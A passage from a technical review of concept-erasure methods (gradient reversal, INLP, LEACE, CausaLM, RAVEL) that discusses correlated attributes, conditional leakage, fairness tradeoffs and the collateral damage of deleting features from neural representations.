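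They also argue that any nonlinear trace of gender in the last layer disappears, because only a linear layer follows it. This holds for the linear layer's scores, which linearly guard gender if the class means of the layer's input are equal. But the network uses those scores to choose between symbols when it produces a transcript, and that choice can expose an attribute that every score guards, as in the earlier example with four labels. The transcript would also reveal gender if men and women in the data said different things.

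### Gradient reversal at a single layer

These demonstrations all used networks that finished training before the eraser was added. Their weights were learned with the attribute present, so it is not surprising that some of them could restore it. In gradient reversal, the later layers train during the removal. They may never develop features that depend on the attribute, or they may learn to rebuild it if that lowers the main-task loss. The eraser experiments don't establish either outcome.

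Whether later layers can rebuild the attribute depends partly on the network's design. They cannot rebuild it if they read only h and h is independent of the attribute.

The guarantee is weaker if later layers receive information about the input that the adversary doesn't read. For example, the adversary might read the average of a transformer's tokens while the next layer reads each token separately, or a connection might skip the adversary's layer. Later layers could then recover the attribute even if what the adversary reads is fully independent of it. To prevent this, the adversary has to read everything that passes to later layers.

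Gradient reversal changes the weights of the layers before h, but the adversary's loss depends only on what reaches h. An early layer can therefore keep the attribute in full if a later one discards it. This does no harm when people use only the final prediction. But anyone who releases or reuses an earlier layer's representations has to test those with a fresh probe too.

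## Attributes correlated with the task, and whether the model uses them

Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data in their main experiments so that an author's group did not help predict sentiment. In real data, the attribute and the task label are often correlated. Some professions employ more men than women, and most patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung. A feature that helps with the task then also predicts the attribute, so it is less clear what an adversary should remove.

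Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that when an attribute is correlated with the task, gradient reversal can fail even if training goes well. Under their causal definition of removal, a coordinate of h belongs to the attribute if changing the attribute in the input would change that coordinate. A clean representation has no such coordinates but keeps everything the task needs. It may still be statistically dependent on the attribute. For example, a clean profession feature may predict gender because men and women enter professions at different rates.

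### The argument of Kumar and colleagues

The argument starts from conditions that favour the probe.

1. A frozen encoder keeps the task features and the attribute features in separate coordinates.
2. Each set of features is enough for a linear classifier to get its own label right on every example.
3. Training looks for the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.
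4. The hard cases follow the correlation. Take a probe that uses only the attribute's own features, and look at the examples nearest its boundary. On these, the task features also point to the correct attribute value.

The widest-margin probe for the attribute therefore gives the task features some weight, although this does not improve its accuracy. Tilting the clean probe by a small angle θ towards the task features multiplies the contribution of the attribute features by cos θ, which is about 1 − θ²/2, while the task features add an amount proportional to sin θ, or about θ. If the tilt is small enough, the gain on the hard cases is larger than the loss. The task features may point the wrong way on the other examples, but those are further from the boundary, so a small tilt there does not reduce the margin.

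The same reasoning applies with the roles exchanged, so the widest-margin task classifier gives some weight to the attribute.

For adversarial removal, Kumar and colleagues add a trainable linear layer after the frozen encoder, followed by a linear task classifier and a linear adversary. The task classifier uses only one direction of this layer's output, so in the proof they replace the representation with a single number s. They then compare a clean layer, which ignores the attribute features, with a tilted layer, which uses them. Both layers classify every example correctly on the task, so s has the same sign in both cases. The adversary's guess depends only on that sign, so its accuracy is the same for both layers, but the tilted layer has the wider task margin.

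A second part of the theorem shows that, under stronger assumptions, the tilted layer also does better on the combined objective, task loss minus adversary loss. Task and attribute labels must agree on the task's hard cases, and the attribute features must help the task on those cases more than they help the adversary on its own hard cases.

### Profession and gender in two dimensions

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a drawing in which one coordinate of h carries profession and the other carries gender. Suppose there are four kinds of people, with labels of 1 and −1:

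| Profession | Gender | Share of people | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | (1, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | 40% | (−1, −1) |
| 1 | −1 | 10% | (2, −2) |
| −1 | 1 | 10% | (−2, 2) |

The second coordinate alone predicts gender perfectly, with a margin of 1. A probe with weights (0.28, 0.96) also predicts gender perfectly but has a margin of 1.24, so maximizing the margin favors this probe, which uses profession.

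Suppose an encoder compresses h into one number s. The task classifier predicts profession from s, and a linear adversary predicts gender from s. The table compares three encoders, and its last column gives the lowest cross-entropy a linear adversary could reach.

| Weights on (profession, gender) | Task margin | Accuracy of guessing gender from the sign of s | Adversary's lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
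| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 80% | 0.642 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 1.24 | 80% | 0.521 |
| (0.95, −0.32) | 0.63 | 80% | 0.693 |

The first encoder is the clean one. The second uses gender and has a wider task margin, yet guessing gender from the sign of s works equally well for both. Anyone who watched only the adversary's accuracy could not tell them apart. (In the original drawing this accuracy is 50%, because the two labels are unrelated overall and only the hard cases follow the pattern.)

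Gradient reversal follows the adversary's loss, however, and that loss does differ between them. A large enough λ would rule out the second encoder, but it would also push training past the clean one, because the loss is highest for the third encoder, where the average of s is the same for both genders. That encoder uses gender too, with a negative weight that cancels what profession reveals. The task and the adversary push the encoder to opposite sides of the clean solution, so training reaches that solution only if λ happens to balance them. This supports the conclusion of Kumar and colleagues by a somewhat different route.

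### Testing the assumptions

Freezing the encoder and separating the features make the proof manageable. Kumar and colleagues list the frozen encoder as a limitation because a real encoder could learn new features or discard old ones.

Reducing the representation to one number seems to me the more serious restriction in the proof, because a real adversary reads all of h. The theorem describes how the task classifier's own score can come to depend on the attribute, but not what a probe could find elsewhere in the representation.

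The adversary must also be linear. With a hidden layer, it could use the size of s as well as its sign. In the example, it could then predict gender perfectly from any of the three encoders, including the clean one.

The max-margin loss is a reasonable stand-in for cross-entropy when a linear boundary separates the classes and training continues indefinitely. The task's classes are assumed to be linearly separable, but the adversary's usually aren't, because it has to predict gender from a number that mostly reflects profession. Its margin then depends entirely on the worst misclassified example, whereas cross-entropy averages over all examples. The claim about the combined objective is therefore less well supported than the claim about accuracy.

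### Experiments with RoBERTa

In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues dropped the frozen encoder and the max-margin loss. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, with a linear task classifier and a linear adversary behind a gradient-reversal layer. They took 10,000 examples from each of three real datasets and made 1,000 synthetic sentences. For the synthetic sentences, they replaced RoBERTa with fixed word vectors and a small trainable layer.

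| Dataset | Task | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "nobody" |
| Twitter, first collection | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter, second collection | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race |
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

For each dataset they varied κ, the share of examples that follow the correlation. If the attribute is the presence of a negation word, for example, these are the contradictions that contain one and the non-contradictions that don't. At κ = 0.5 the task label and the attribute are unrelated, and at κ = 1 each determines the other.

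To measure whether the task classifier relies on the attribute, they look at the minority examples, which go against the correlation. The spuriousness score is

|1 − A / A*|

where A is the classifier's accuracy on the minority examples and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. They estimate A* by training on examples that all share one attribute value, so that the attribute can't help. If the clean classifier is right 80% of the time and the tested one 60%, the score is 0.25.

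In the synthetic sentences, one can change the attribute directly by adding or deleting filler words and measure how much the predicted probability changes. This direct measure correlated with the spuriousness score at 0.83 when 10% of the labels were randomly flipped and at 0.95 when 30% were. Because the score uses an absolute value, a classifier that does better than the clean one on minority examples also gets a positive score. The third encoder in the example above might be such a classifier. A positive score can therefore mean either reliance on the attribute or overcorrection.

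On MultiNLI, gradient reversal gave a lower score than ordinary training at every κ, but the score was still well above zero. On the two Twitter collections, it did not reduce the score significantly. Kumar and colleagues tried values of λ up to 2, and none brought the score to zero.

On MultiNLI, the attribute probe's accuracy also levelled off above 50%, at a value that rose with κ. Even perfect removal would produce this pattern, because clean task features predict the attribute with accuracy κ, so the probe's accuracy alone does not show whether removal succeeded. In a separate test, a probe for an attribute that the encoder had never learned scored about 50% at κ = 0.5 and higher as κ increased.

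The synthetic text gave the clearest evidence of harm. Without label noise, both training methods scored zero. With 10% noise, ordinary training still scored zero, but gradient reversal scored above zero, and its score rose with κ. Gradient reversal seems to have created the dependence it was supposed to remove. Heavier dropout reduced the problem, which fits the theory that the problem comes from how training chooses among accurate classifiers.

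Kumar and colleagues also started from classifiers that made little use of the spurious attribute. They first trained on data with κ = 0.5, then switched on gradient reversal and continued training on correlated data. The spuriousness score was low in the first phase and rose in the second, on both synthetic text and MultiNLI.

I find the MultiNLI half of this result hard to interpret. The data and the method changed together, and ordinary training on correlated MultiNLI data gives an even higher score than gradient reversal does, so the switch to correlated data could account for the whole rise. On synthetic text, gradient reversal did cause the rise, because ordinary training on correlated data kept the score at zero.

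### Readable among examples with the same task label

In the profession example, the third encoder made the average of s equal for both genders only by pushing their scores apart within each profession. People with profession 1 score 0.63 if their gender is 1 and 2.53 if it is −1. A proof by He and colleagues shows that something like this must happen whenever the task and the attribute are correlated. They call the result conditional leakage, meaning that h reveals more about the attribute than the task label already does.

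In their X-ray example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute is the chest tube. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a collapsed lung among those with a tube, and π₀ the share among those without. The proof takes any linear score of h and supposes that it has no conditional leakage in its averages:

1. The score averages g₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and g₀ for the rest, whether or not they have a tube.
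2. The average over all patients with a tube then differs from the average over all patients without one by (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀).
3. Linear guardedness makes this difference zero.
4. Since π₁ and π₀ differ, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score no longer separates the two diagnoses on average.

A linear score that still separates the diagnoses must therefore differ between patients with and without a tube, even when they have the same diagnosis. The proof makes no assumption about how the representation was produced, so it covers gradient reversal against a perfect linear adversary as well as post-hoc erasure.

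Full statistical independence does not help. He and colleagues prove a parallel result for scores of any kind. If h is independent of a correlated attribute but still informative about the task, it must reveal information about the attribute to anyone who knows the task label. This can happen even when the attribute and the label are uncorrelated. If the label y and the attribute z are independent coin flips and h records only whether they match, h alone carries no information about z, but h and y together determine it.

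The measured results come from LEACE, not gradient reversal. The data are 19,237 X-rays from one hospital. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the rest, so the two are strongly correlated. The table gives the AUROC of new probes on new patients, where chance is 0.5. Each tube figure comes from the better of a linear probe and a small network, unless the row is labeled otherwise. The probes in the same-diagnosis rows also received the diagnosis.

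| What the probe predicts | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

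After LEACE, the release still revealed information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides, since a probe reached an AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. The probe on all patients didn't show this, because its AUROC of 0.804 was lower than the 0.886 achieved by predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone.

Most of that 0.771 is nonlinear information, which LEACE does not target, and some of the linear probe's 0.606 comes from fitting the eraser on other patients. To isolate the conflict shown in the proof, He et al. fitted the eraser on the released images themselves. A linear probe given the diagnosis then scored 0.564 on images with one diagnosis and 0.530 on images with the other. The theoretical effect is real but was small here, and only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

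The last column of the table shows results for a variant of LEACE that, within each diagnosis, gives patients with and without the tube the same mean representation, while keeping what the diagnosis itself implies about the tube. It hid the tube about as well among patients with the same diagnosis, and it avoided about three quarters of the linear probe's loss on the main task. A natural counterpart in gradient reversal would be a separate adversary for each task label. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they gave their adversary the true income label along with the model's prediction.

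On photographs of celebrities, with 85 pairs of attributes and four encoders, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage. These figures are mainly further evidence that linear erasure leaves nonlinear information, because most of the pairs were only weakly correlated and nonlinear probes did just as well without the task label. They therefore don't show that the problem is worse here than on X-rays. For one encoder, a linear probe given the task label averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly correlated third, as expected from the proof.

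### A lower bound on task error

Removing a correlated attribute can also force a model to make mistakes. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower bound on the task error of any classifier that predicts the positive label equally often in two groups, a condition called demographic parity, when the groups differ in how often the task label is positive. If h is independent of the attribute, every classifier whose only input is h meets this condition.

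Let p₁ and p₀ be the true shares of positives in the two groups, and e₁ and e₀ the classifier's error rates in them. Then

e₁ + e₀ ≥ |p₁ − p₀|

To prove the simplest case, suppose the classifier predicts positive for the same share r of each group. If the true share of positives in a group is p, the error rate in that group is at least |r − p|, because the share of positive predictions is off by that amount. With true shares p₁ and p₀, the two groups' error rates therefore sum to at least |r − p₁| + |r − p₀|, which is never less than |p₁ − p₀|.

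With the X-ray figures, the error rates for patients with and without a tube must add up to at least 0.77. But because only 7% of the images show a tube, a classifier could be perfect on patients without one and wrong on 77% of those with one, and its overall error would still be under 6%. Main-task accuracy averaged over all patients would barely reflect these errors, so evaluations should report the error for each group when the groups differ in size.

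The bound applies only when the predictions are independent of the attribute, which linear guardedness does not guarantee. This is why the small network in the X-ray table could lose so little performance after LEACE. When the groups have equal shares of positives, as in the balanced tweet data, the bound is zero and removal need not reduce performance.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) replaces demographic parity with two other goals. Accuracy parity requires equal error rates in the two groups, and equalized odds requires predictions to be independent of the attribute among examples with the same true label. A perfect classifier satisfies both, however different the groups are. Choosing between these goals and demographic parity is partly a moral decision, because if the true labels reflect past discrimination, an employer may have reason to avoid predicting them perfectly.

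### Presence and use

The task classifier may ignore attribute information that a probe can read from h. Kumar and colleagues make this point against Elazar and Goldberg, who treated leakage to a newly trained probe as a failure of removal. Leakage matters for privacy, but finding out whether a model's decisions depend on the attribute requires a different test.

The most direct way to test whether a model uses an attribute is to change the attribute in the input and see whether the prediction changes, as with the filler words in the synthetic sentences. This is possible for few attributes. One can swap "he" for "she" in a biography, but nobody knows how to rewrite a tweet as its author would have written it with a different upbringing. The alternative is to change the attribute in the network's internal representations.

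In *CausaLM* (2021), Feder, Oved and colleagues do this with gradient reversal. They want to know how much a concept, such as the gender of a person in a text, affects a classifier built on BERT. Their method has four steps:

1. Continue BERT's original training on text, with an added classification head that predicts the concept from behind a gradient-reversal layer. The result is a second BERT that has ideally forgotten the concept.
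2. During the same training, have the second BERT predict related concepts with an ordinary gradient, so that it doesn't forget those as well.
3. Train a task classifier on each version of BERT.
4. Run both classifiers on the same texts and average the difference between their output probabilities. This average is the estimated effect of the concept.

They checked the method on sentences built from templates, where replacing a name changes the person's apparent gender or race and so reveals its true effect on the classifier's output. Their estimate was closer to the true effect than one obtained by simply comparing texts with and without the concept. That simple comparison is biased when the concept is correlated with something else that influences the classifier.

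The estimate depends on how well the first step removes the concept. If the concept survives, as gender did when Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT against a linear adversary, the estimated effect can be small even when the classifier relies heavily on the concept. The second step is a sensible precaution, but the conflict that He and colleagues describe limits it. If a related concept is strongly correlated with the removed one, an encoder that keeps the related concept linearly readable cannot also be free of linear information about the removed concept both overall and within each value of the related concept. Because the two classifiers come from separate training runs, part of the difference between them may be unrelated to the concept. Continuing BERT's training for the same number of steps without the adversary would show how large that part is.

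Amnesic probing uses INLP to delete the attribute from the finished representation, so it tests the original model directly, whereas *CausaLM* can test it only through a retrained copy.

### Collateral damage

Amnesic probing treats a drop in task accuracy after an attribute is deleted as evidence that the model used the attribute. This inference fails if the deletion also removes something else the model needs. Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use the attribute, so deleting it should have had no effect. On MultiNLI, INLP reduced such a classifier to random guessing for every κ above 0.5, and on both Twitter collections accuracy fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would therefore wrongly imply that all these classifiers used the attribute.

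This happens because the probe can use the task feature, as the gender probe used profession. INLP deletes the direction that the probe uses, so it deletes part of the task feature and mixes what is left with the attribute. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. With κ = 0.8 on synthetic text, the classifier did not use sentence length at first, but by the time task accuracy first dropped, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Retraining the final layer after each deletion reduced the loss of accuracy, but the loss was still more than 20% at high κ.

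Elazar and colleagues anticipated the general worry, so they also deleted random directions and gave the labels back to the model. The random control can't rule out damage to correlated features, because the probe's directions systematically coincide with directions the task needs and random ones seldom do.

Giving the labels back is a better control but not a decisive one. If the attribute is correlated with the task, its labels help with the task whether or not the model used the attribute before. In the experiment on parts of speech, BERT predicted words better with the labels than it had before the deletion, so the recovery must include help that the original model never had. I still think the experiment is reasonably good evidence that BERT used parts of speech, because the drop after the deletion was much larger than in the random control, and it would be strange if a language model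 made no use of them.

LEACE makes the smallest possible change to the representation, which limits the damage compared with INLP but doesn't eliminate it. In the X-ray experiment, the linear probe's AUROC for a collapsed lung fell from 0.886 to 0.808 among images with no tube, where the loss can't come from the probe no longer detecting one. When the eraser worked within each diagnosis, the AUROC on these images was 0.854.

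Kumar and colleagues recommend first running any removal method on a clean classifier, one that does not use the attribute. If the classifier changes, the method is doing damage, and a drop in another model's accuracy should be discounted by at least the size of that change. This control takes little compute and directly addresses correlated features, but it requires data in which the attribute can be held constant.

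### Swapping a value instead of deleting it

Deletion can also give the later layers inputs unlike any they have processed before. Replacing the attribute's value with one the model produced for a different input avoids much of this problem. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RAVEL*, on this idea and applied it to the language model Llama2-7B.

To check a claim that a certain set of directions in the model holds a city's continent, for example, the benchmark runs two tests. The first gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", but sets those directions to the values they take in a sentence about Tokyo. If the claim is right, the model should answer "Asia". The second makes the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French", since a set of directions that also changed the language would hold more than the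 continent. The benchmark averages the success rates of the two tests.

Directions found by training against a linear adversary, as in R-LACE, scored 48.8% on cities and other entities not seen in training. Swapping the entire representation, without trying to isolate anything, scored 40.5%. The best method, which learned its directions from the swaps, scored 60.1%. The directions that most help a linear adversary are evidently not quite the ones the model uses, at least in this model and at the positions Huang and colleagues examined.

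Correlation also makes attributes hard to separate here. None of the supervised methods could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, although they could separate its language from its continent. Perhaps better methods will manage it. But the model may not represent country and language separately, in which case asking whether it uses one and not the other has no clear answer.
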